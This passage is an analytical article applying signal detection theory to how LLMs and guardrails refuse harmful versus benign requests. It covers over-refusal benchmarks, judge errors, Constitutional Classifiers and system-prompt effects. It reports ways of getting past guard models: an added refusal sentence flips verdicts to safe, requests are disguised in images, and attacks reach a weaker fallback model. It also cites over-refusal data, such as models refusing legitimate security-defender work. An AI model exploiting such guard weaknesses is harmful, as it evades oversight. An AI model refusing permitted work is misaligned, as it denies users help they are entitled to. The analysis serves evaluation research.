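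The hard subset may contain a larger share of toxic prompts than the full set. It includes only prompts that at least three leading models refused, and models refuse toxic prompts more often than safe ones. Cui and colleagues list six such models and give refusal rates on the full set for five of them. Together, those five averaged 0.31 refusals per prompt. Three refusals among the six require at least two among the five, so at most 15.5% of prompts could have qualified. If half of the hidden toxic prompts qualified, they would make up at least 6% of the hard subset.

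If a share m of the benign set is really harmful, and the model refuses those requests as often as other harmful ones, the measured false-alarm rate is

(1 − m)·FA + m·H

This table shows the effect on two models:

| Harmful share of benign set | d′ and c if H = 90%, FA = 5% | d′ and c if H = 95%, FA = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.93, 0.18 | 4.22, 0.47 |
| 1.8% | 2.79, 0.12 | 3.66, 0.18 |
| 5% | 2.61, 0.02 | 3.27, −0.01 |
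| 10% | 2.38, −0.09 | 2.93, −0.18 |

Both d′ and c fall, and the drops are larger for the better model. The opposite error, benign requests in the harmful set, lowers d′ but raises c. If 5% of the harmful set were benign, the first model's d′ would fall to 2.71 and its c would rise to 0.29.

Mislabeled requests can distort a comparison of a model with and without a defense, even when both conditions use the same requests. Suppose a reminder only lowers the model's threshold for refusing, raising H from 60% to 90% and FA from 0.4% to 5%. The true d′ is 2.93 in both conditions. If 5% of the requests labeled benign are actually harmful, the measured FA rises from 3.4% to 9.3%, and d′ appears to rise from 2.08 to 2.61, so a pure threshold shift looks like better discrimination.

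### Who decides that a request is benign

Some of these "errors" are disagreements about which requests are safe. On OR-Bench's panel, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 83% of prompts and with Llama-3-70B on 82%. Claude 3 Opus agreed with those two on only 53% and 56%, and Cui and colleagues left it off the panel as too conservative. Claude 3 Opus's d′ of 0.73 on the hard subset therefore partly reflects this disagreement. The three human workers in the 100-prompt test also disagreed a good deal, which Cui and colleagues attribute to gaps in specialist knowledge.

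*OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of over-refusal for image generators, had people check its automatic filter on 100 prompts per category. In every category, more than 92% of the prompts that the filter labeled benign were benign. This is a good result, but several percent of the benign labels could still be wrong.

More careful annotation can't settle every case. OpenAI's guidelines say that a model should tell a shop owner about common shoplifting methods, although a thief could use the same answer. Under a stricter policy, refusing that question would count as a hit instead of a false alarm. A study can handle this by reporting d′ separately for requests that annotators agreed on and those they disagreed on.

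### Keyword matching, model judges and partial refusals

The simplest judge searches a response for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". Cui and colleagues compared this method with GPT-4 on samples from six models. The keyword search found fewer refusals than GPT-4 did for all six, by between 0.2 points for Claude 3 Opus and 5.5 points for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

A judge can distort d′ even if it errs at the same rate on harmful and benign requests. Suppose a model has an H of 95% and an FA of 5%, which gives a d′ of 3.29 and a c of 0. A judge that misses a tenth of refusals would lower d′ to 2.75 and raise c to 0.32. A judge that counts a tenth of non-refusals as refusals would also lower d′ to 2.75, but it would lower c to −0.32.

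Model judges usually agree with human labels on ordinary responses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the classifier WildGuard matched the consensus of three human annotators on 96.3% of XSTest responses, compared with 90.0% for keyword matching. A model judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) matched the agreed human label on 95 of 100 responses. Human annotators also disagree with each other sometimes. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), three authors labeled 50 responses, and each pair agreed on 82% to 90% of them.

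Average agreement can hide large errors on particular models. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) rechecked 218,901 responses, from 26 models, that a judge had labeled as refusals, and flagged 36.5% as probably not genuine refusals. Correcting for this reduced the estimated penalty of safety training from 20.5% to 1.9% for the small model FANAR-1.9B, but made little difference for most of the others. Mishra and colleagues likewise found that keyword labels were mostly wrong for OLMoE-1B-7B on the prompts that models handled differently.

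Responses that combine help with reluctance are the hardest to label, and studies use different rules for them. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "partial refusal" for an answer that complies but adds a disclaimer or ethical comment. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the harmful details as compliance, and an on-topic answer without those details as a refusal.

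Many studies also use a different judge for each rate. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3 to measure attack success and keywords to measure over-refusal, because a harm classifier can't detect over-refusal. It correctly labels the refusal of a harmless question as safe content.

This is reasonable for each rate alone, but combining the two rates can inflate d′. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of benign ones, and gives vague, harmless answers to another 10% of each kind.

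| Rule | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count only refusals | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Count refusals and vague answers | 90% | 15% | 2.32 | −0.12 |
| Harm judge for H, refusal judge for FA | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |

The mixed rule gives a higher d′ than either consistent rule, because a vague response counts as a success on harmful requests and is not penalized on benign ones. The rates from the diffusion-model study mix the rules this way, so d′ for those models may be too high.

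### Refusals followed by harmful content

A model sometimes says it can't help and then helps. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether external classifiers, or guard models, handle such responses correctly. They added one sentence of refusal to harmful responses from a standard test set, leaving the harmful content unchanged. As a control, they added neutral sentences, including one about the capital of France.

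The table gives the share of 282 harmful responses for which at least one of three added sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to safe.

| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentence | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
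| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2-derived | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The training data are a likely explanation. WildGuardMix contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful", so a guard can learn that refusal wording means safety. The Aegis2 data include a wider range of safe responses, such as warnings and offers of other help, and guards trained on them barely showed the effect. Switching off a small set of internal components reduced the average failure rate of seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little change in their ability to recognize real refusals.

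This error matters for prompt reminders because a reminder could make a model apologize more without withholding more. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests with or without the reminder, but the reminder makes it apologize before answering the rest. If the judge mistakes a quarter of those answers for refusals, the measured H rises to 70%. With FA unchanged, d′ appears to rise by 0.27 and c to fall by 0.14, although users receive the same harmful content. If the model also apologizes before benign answers, and the study uses a refusal judge that mistakes some of those answers for refusals, the measured FA rises as well and d′ may fall.

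Judges also make the opposite error, overstating attack success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that model judges did this and were only slightly better than chance on responses to attacks, where the text often looks unlike the judges' training examples. The error makes the measured H and d′ too low and c too high.

If human checks show that a judge detects a share s of real refusals and wrongly flags a share f of other responses, the true hit rate is

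H = (measured H − f)/(s − f)

The same formula corrects FA. But s and f need separate estimates for each model, for each kind of request, and with and without the defense, because the mix of responses changes. The correction is also useless for a judge whose accuracy is close to chance, since s − f is then close to zero.

### Defenses that react to a word or a position

Tests can also overstate how well a defense distinguishes attacks from benign requests if the benign requests lack the features that trigger the defense. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used only benign inputs to examine defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads.

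One experiment put two unrelated exam questions in the same prompt. Llama 3 with a defense called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without the defense, it refused 0.5% and 4%. Mistral with another defense, SecAlign, refused 1.1% and 89.6%. Both defenses retrain the model on attacks that usually appear late in the prompt, so these models seem to have learned to treat anything in that position as an attack.

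The study also tested five external filters on 113 benign prompts with words common in attacks. The paper says that a single such word raises false refusals by up to 50%, but this figure compares two different sets of prompts. A better test removed the words from the same prompts:

| Filter | Refused with the words | Refused without them | Change in z(FA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% | −0.81 |
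| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% | −0.27 |
| PromptGuard2 | 11.5% | 1.7% | −0.92 |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% | −0.32 |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% | −0.04 |

The words matter for some filters, but they account for few of the refusals by FMOPS and Deepset. On the z scale, PromptGuard2 was about as sensitive to them as ProtectAIv2, though its refusal rate fell by only a third as many points. For a given H, a benign set without these words would overstate d′ by the size of the change in the last column, and c by half as much.

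### How much of the refusing a guardrail does

A guardrail in front of a model can block a request before the model receives it, and the model can refuse requests that get through. Papers usually report only the total refusals. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by counting exact copies of the guardrail's fixed refusal message, then using a judge to find refusals among the model's own responses.

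They put WildGuard in front of two open models that accept images and text, and ran 100 harmful requests in each condition. Only the text that the guardrail could read differed between the three settings:

| Text the guardrail reads | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request is in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
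| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last setting cannot occur in deployment, because a real guardrail doesn't have the plain request. But evaluation code can easily give the guardrail that request by accident if a test record stores it with the disguised version. The team audited several other released evaluation tools and found the same risk, but they found no published result that it had inflated.

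A guardrail's share of blocked attacks can overstate the harm it prevents, because the guardrail acts first and gets credit for blocking requests that the model would have refused anyway. Comparing the defended model with the undefended one measures the actual benefit. WildGuard lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points when it read the disguised request, which is the realistic test, and by 38 to 59 points when it read the plain request. In one case, attack success fell from 57% to 48% with the disguised request and to 1% with the plain one. If H is 1 minus attack success, z(H) rose by 0.23 and 2.50 respectively. With FA unchanged, the plain-request test would overstate d′ by about 2.3 and make c about 1.1 too low.

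A system's total refusals don't show whether its guardrail works, because the model may refuse requests that the guardrail missed. In a test on one model, 100 harmful requests were presented in images. With a guardrail that could read images, the system refused all 100, and the guardrail blocked 99 of them. With a text-only guardrail, the system still refused 91, although the guardrail blocked none. In a related test on another model, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 blocked no harmful or benign images, so each had a d′ of zero on images.

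With a reminder, the model writes every refusal itself, so the defense produces no separate message to count. Measuring the reminder's contribution requires testing the same model without it.

### High refusal rates with little discrimination

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks. Each task has a benign version about a human protein, a borderline version about a serious pathogen, and a dual-use version about a toxin or tightly regulated organism. The three versions are otherwise nearly identical. Each model answered every prompt five times.

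Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate (94.6%), but it refused benign and dual-use requests almost equally often. The paper ranks models by Youden's J, the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign one. We calculated the d′ and c values below from those two rates.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 2.78 | 0.49 |
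| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 3.3 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.96 | −0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 0.09 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.30 | −1.52 |

J is a much better guide than the refusal rate, but it still depends on the threshold, as in the earlier table of indices. With equal spread,

J = Φ(d′/2 − c) − Φ(−d′/2 − c)

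For a given d′, J peaks when the threshold c is zero. GPT-5.5 has more than three times the J of GLM-5, yet GLM-5 has the higher d′. GLM-5's J is low because the model refuses almost nothing. At the same d′ and a c of zero, its J would be about 0.49, though its d′ is a rough estimate because it depends on very few benign refusals. Kimi's J would still be only about 0.12 at a c of zero, so its threshold does not fully explain its low J.

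Weidener and colleagues call the change from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 a "calibration regression" because J fell by 65%. Benign refusals more than doubled, which hinders researchers, but the model's discrimination may not have changed. Both versions refused every dual-use request, so their d′ values depend on the log-linear correction. A pure threshold shift could have raised the true H from 99.8% to 99.997%, and both would appear as 100% in this test.

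J also depends on which requests count as harmful. Dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so a model that answers them may be following a defensible policy. The paper calculates a second J that replaces the dual-use prompts with 15 explicitly harmful ones. With this change, J rises from 0.06 to 0.89 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and falls from 0.38 to 0.06 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

The paper also defines refusal in two ways. It counts direct and indirect refusals in the rates for individual models, but direct refusals and empty or off-topic responses in the totals for each risk level. GPT-5.4 Mini's dual-use refusal rate is 42.1% under the first definition and 31.0% under the second.

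### Answers between refusal and compliance

Cui and colleagues conclude that "refusal is a false binary", because a model can respond without refusing and without giving the harmful answer. In RefusalBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial help on 64.3% of dual-use requests. If responses are scored only as refusal or compliance, these count as full compliance, though some may have left out the dangerous part.

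OpenAI has built a training method around this middle ground. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that refusal training makes too much depend on how a user words a request. OpenAI's o3 fully answered one question about igniting fireworks material, but refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. Their alternative rewards the model for

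r = h × s

where h is the helpfulness of the response and s its safety, each from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. A safe response can earn a high reward by answering the question, giving general information, or declining and suggesting something useful.

The paper compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new training method made responses to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. The paper also reports greater helpfulness, but it averages helpfulness only over safe responses, so the two models' averages can cover different sets of responses and are harder to compare. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative. It keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the refusal toward explanations and safe alternatives.

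Signal detection theory can handle graded responses in the same way as confidence ratings. Raters order each response by how much it withholds, and every boundary between levels then acts as a threshold. For example, a new defense might change a model's responses like this:

| Requests | Full answer | Limited answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, before | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Harmful, after | 10% | 50% | 40% |
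| Benign, before | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Benign, after | 90% | 8% | 2% |

If only refusals count, H falls from 50% to 40%, FA from 3% to 2%, and d′ from 1.88 to 1.80. If limited answers count too, H rises from 70% to 90%, FA falls from 15% to 10%, and d′ rises from 1.56 to 2.56. The AUC, counting ties as half, rises from 0.80 to 0.91, so the graded analysis shows an improvement that counting only refusals does not.

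Two boundaries also give two points on the ROC curve, enough to estimate its slope without changing the prompt. RefusalBench's pooled rates give a slope of about 0.63, but this is only an illustration because the figure mixes very different models. The same calculation would work for one model if a study published that model's benign responses by level.

The scale has to measure one thing, and a clarifying question has no obvious place on it because it withholds the answer only temporarily. The middle levels are also the hardest to label. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a judge and a human annotator rated refusals from 1 to 5 on one quality measure. Their scores differed by an average of 0.26 points when the annotator chose 1 or 5, but by 1.26 points when the annotator chose a score in between.

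## Where deployed systems set the threshold

Shifting the threshold can be the right choice even if the model gets no better at telling harmful requests from benign ones, because a model that answers too many harmful requests may need to refuse more readily. Whether the shift is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of error is, neither of which H and FA measure.

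### Deriving the best threshold

Suppose a request produces evidence x. Let f_h(x) and f_b(x) be the heights of the harmful and benign curves at that point, and suppose that only errors have a cost. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

P(harmful) × f_h(x) × cost of a harmful answer > P(benign) × f_b(x) × cost of a wrongful refusal

The ratio f_h(x)/f_b(x) is called the likelihood ratio. It says how many times more likely this evidence is from a harmful request than from a benign one. At the best cut the two sides are equal, so

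f_h(x)/f_b(x) = [P(benign)/P(harmful)] × [cost of a wrongful refusal / cost of a harmful answer]

Call the right-hand side β. The rule works for curves of any shape, provided that the likelihood ratio rises with x. If the curves are normal and equally wide, the likelihood ratio at the cut is e^(d′c), which gives the best threshold directly:

c = ln(β)/d′

Take a system with d′ = 3 and traffic in which one request in 1,000 is harmful. The best threshold then depends on how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one harmful answer:

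| One harmful answer costs as much as | Best c | H | FA | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wrongful refusals | 1.53 | 49% | 0.12% | 29% |
| 100 | 0.77 | 77% | 1.2% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 93% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | −0.77 | 99% | 23% | 0.4% |

At c = 0, the system refuses about 933 of the 1,000 harmful requests in every million. It also refuses about 66,700 of the 999,000 benign ones, so only 1.4% of its refusals are correct. This is still the best the system can do if one harmful answer is as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals. That ratio could plausibly be far higher for help with a biological weapon, and it is surely lower for a rude joke.

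Few products could turn away one honest user in 15. Lowering the false-alarm rate (FA) to 0.1% cuts the hit rate (H) to about 46%, and two-thirds of refusals are still wrong. Blocking 95% of attacks at that false-alarm rate requires a d′ of about 4.7, and moving the threshold does not raise d′.

Youden's J weights both error rates equally, which is appropriate only when β is 1. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, β is 1 only when a harmful answer is 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

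An operator deciding whether to add a reminder can't slide the cut to the best position, because the choice is between two points. The reminder is worth adding if

(rise in H)/(rise in FA) > β

This version needs no assumption about the curves. In the example near the start, a pure threshold shift raised H from 33% to 77% and FA from 3% to 23%, so H rose about 2.2 times as much as FA. With one harmful request in 1,000, the shift is worthwhile only if a harmful answer does more harm than about 450 wrongful refusals. If one request in ten were harmful, as might happen on a service under sustained attack, a harmful answer would only have to do more harm than about four.

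### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published more than most about a filter for requests that are rare but could cause severe harm. It trains its classifiers on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, the "constitution". The versions described here screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 of them. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe that cost and refusal rate as limits on deployment, and compare four later designs:

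| System | Computing cost, relative | Serious vulnerabilities / attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with a probe as the first stage | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

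The production version refused 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a month-long trial. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an earlier rate of 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the last-generation system refused only 0.073%, so by that comparison most of the drop came before the new designs.

A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers on more than five of eight target questions. These figures can't be converted to H or d′, because testers make many failed attempts on the way to a success, so dividing vulnerabilities by attempts doesn't give a miss rate. The counts are also small. If the production version were no more robust than the last generation, there would still be about a 15% chance of it having at most one of the two systems' 14 vulnerabilities. The reduction in computation is much better established.

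One result in the paper does allow a rough estimate of d′. The team set a probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, then ran it on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The attack success rate was about 1.4%. If we take H to be 98.6%, d′ is about 5.3, above the 4.7 in the example, and c is 0.45.

But ordinary conversations are easy to tell apart from attacks. The probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, although the paper gives no rate. If it had flagged 2% of them, d′ for scientists would be about 4.3. H may also include some attacks that failed because the model's answer was harmless, regardless of what the probe did. And H measured on a fixed set of attacks may not hold once attackers adapt to the defense.

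Under the cost rule, the first stage of the two-stage design can have a very low threshold, because a false alarm there only triggers a second check, which the user doesn't notice. In the production version, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, roughly 110 times as much as the system refused.

### A production system prompt, on and off

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also includes a comparison directly relevant to prompt reminders. It gives results for several models through the API with no system prompt, and on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra classifiers it uses in production. The harmful and benign requests cover the same 16 policy areas and seven languages, and the benign ones are on sensitive subjects.

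The d′ and c values here, and the slope needed for a pure threshold shift, are new calculations from the card's rates.

| Model | H | FA | d′ | c | Slope needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% | 4.91 → 4.78 | 0.66 → 0.21 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% | 4.35 → 4.57 | 0.34 → −0.12 | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% | 5.59 → 5.12 | 0.92 → −0.04 | 0.6 |
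| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% | unknown → 5.30 | unknown → 0.05 | unknown |

On Opus 5, the system prompt produced something close to a pure threshold shift. On Sonnet 5, d′ rose by 0.22, about four times the margin of error implied by the card's error bars, although a slope of 1.6 would remove the gain. The apparent loss on Fable 5 depends on a starting false-alarm rate of 0.01%, with an error bar of ±0.01%. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, had a false-alarm rate of 0.03% in the same test without a system prompt. The difference between those two rates is enough to change d′ by almost 0.3.

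For Fable 5.1, a pure shift would fit if the true rate of wrongful refusals without the prompt was about 1 in 9,000.

All four models refused more readily, and none showed a large change in discrimination. The pattern is similar to that in the older benchmark tables, although these models are much stronger, with d′ values near 5 instead of 2 or 3. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a reminder, because a production system prompt contains much more than safety instructions.

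The two rates also follow different scoring rules. H is the share of responses that did not help with the harm, while FA counts only refusals, and mixing the two rules can inflate d′. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 often declined the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, particularly about illegal drugs. Anthropic graded these responses as harmful and found that the claude.ai prompt removed much of the problem. Some of the rise in H may therefore have come from the model leaving out such detail rather than refusing more often.

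The two-point rule helps estimate whether the prompt is worth its false alarms. On Opus 5, H rose by 2.20 points and FA by 0.38, a ratio of 5.8. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and all the benign ones were as sensitive as those in the test, the prompt would be worth using if a harmful answer were more than about 170 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The corresponding figures are about 380 for Sonnet 5 and about 70 for Fable 5.1. Most real requests are less sensitive than the test's, so the true break-even points are probably lower.

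### One model, two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they differ only in that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable is open to everyone because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programs.

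This can make sense under the cost rule because verification changes P(harmful). Suppose that one request in 1,000 from the general public is harmful but only one in 100,000 from verified organizations, and that a harmful answer is as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals. With d′ = 3, the best c is 0 for the public and about 1.5 for the verified group.

| Per million requests | Best c | Wrongful refusals | Harmful answers |
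|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 0.0 | 66,700 | 67 |
| Verified organizations | 1.5 | 1,200 | 5 |

The system misses half of the harmful requests from the verified group, but that group sends so few that the system still gives fewer harmful answers. Someone looking only at the text would see only a shift in threshold between the two groups. Across all users, however, the system discriminates better than one that ignores identity, because verification supplies evidence that the request doesn't contain. The example probably overstates d′ for security researchers, because their benign requests look more like attacks than the public's do.

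Anthropic also varies what it blocks by the kind of work. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs. The distinction again reflects base rates, because Anthropic believes searches of compiled programs more often come from attackers.

The other factor in β is how much damage each kind of error does, and harmful answers from more capable models do more damage. Anthropic said it set a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because of the model's increased cyber capabilities, and accepted that its classifiers would block some benign work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar margin as temporary, while the company works on false positives. With d′ = 3, the best c falls by 0.77 if a harmful answer does ten times as much damage.

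Operators can also flag more requests when a wrongful flag does less harm to the user. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that triggered the safeguards to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. A benign user whose request is flagged then gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none. Safe completions reduce the harm in a similar way. However, sending flagged requests to a weaker model also lets attackers try that model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

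### Figures for only one side

Most public figures about the Fable safeguards cover either harmful or benign requests, but not both, so they don't yield a d′. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that a new Fable 5 classifier blocked one known attack technique in over 99% of cases. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries, and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. Both results measure only how much was blocked, so a filter that blocked every request would have scored better.

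Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but outside testers encountered them far more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. All three figures could be accurate, since few ordinary sessions involve biology or cybersecurity. For the same reason, an operator serving biologists would learn almost nothing from the average about how often its own users would be refused.

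Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that accepted the fallback model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Choosing between them means deciding how heavily to penalize a false alarm. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber safeguards raised false alarms on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

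The Opus 5.5 card describes its agent test results in words and gives no rates. Without the extra production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, and refused malicious requests least often. Both results suggest a higher refusal threshold, but without rates, readers can't tell whether the model's ability to distinguish malicious requests from benign ones also changed.

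### Security defenders who say they are authorized

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, examined whether users could explain who they are instead of going through verification, which takes effort. It tested three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B) on 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts came from defenders, so every refusal counts as a false alarm.

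The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, ranging from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. The rate varied much more by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malicious software, but none of those about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

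Prompts that claimed authorization, for example by mentioning being on the defending team, were refused more often than the others (21.8% versus 11.6%). When the prompts with the claim were rewritten without it, their refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The claim is associated with a rise of about 0.3 in z(FA), less than half the difference associated with the attack vocabulary.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The published percentages imply that only about 125 prompts mentioned authorization, so the fall after rewriting amounts to about ten refusals. Both the paper and Scale's summary, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), describe rewriting refused prompts. If the team reran only those prompts, the refusal rate could not have risen, and ordinary variation between runs would have lowered it even if the claims of authorization had no effect. The paper's most striking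 figure, a 50.0% refusal rate for prompts with both a claim of authorization and attack vocabulary, seems to come from about ten prompts.

The refusal counts are also uncertain. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals with a list of phrases, which they checked against human labels on 200 responses. The list flagged 50% of these as refusals and the human majority 35%, so they call their rates upper bounds, but this doesn't follow. The published agreement of 80% implies that about 35 of the 100 flagged responses were not refusals, and about 5 of the 100 unflagged ones were. If those shares hold across the full dataset, the two kinds of error almost cancel, leaving the overall rate at about 12%.

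Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may treat a claim of authorization as a sign of an attempted jailbreak. Anyone can type such a claim, and by the likelihood-ratio rule it should count in the user's favor only if honest users make it more often than attackers do. If attackers make it more often, refusing more is correct, even though it is unfair to the honest defender. Campbell and colleagues propose making authorization a signal from the system instead of text in the prompt, which is roughly what a verification program provides.

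The study included no harmful requests, so nobody can compute d′ from it. If the claim raises attackers' refusal rate by the same 0.3 on the z scale, it only shifts the threshold. If the claim makes refusals less likely for attackers but more likely for defenders, it makes the model worse at telling them apart.
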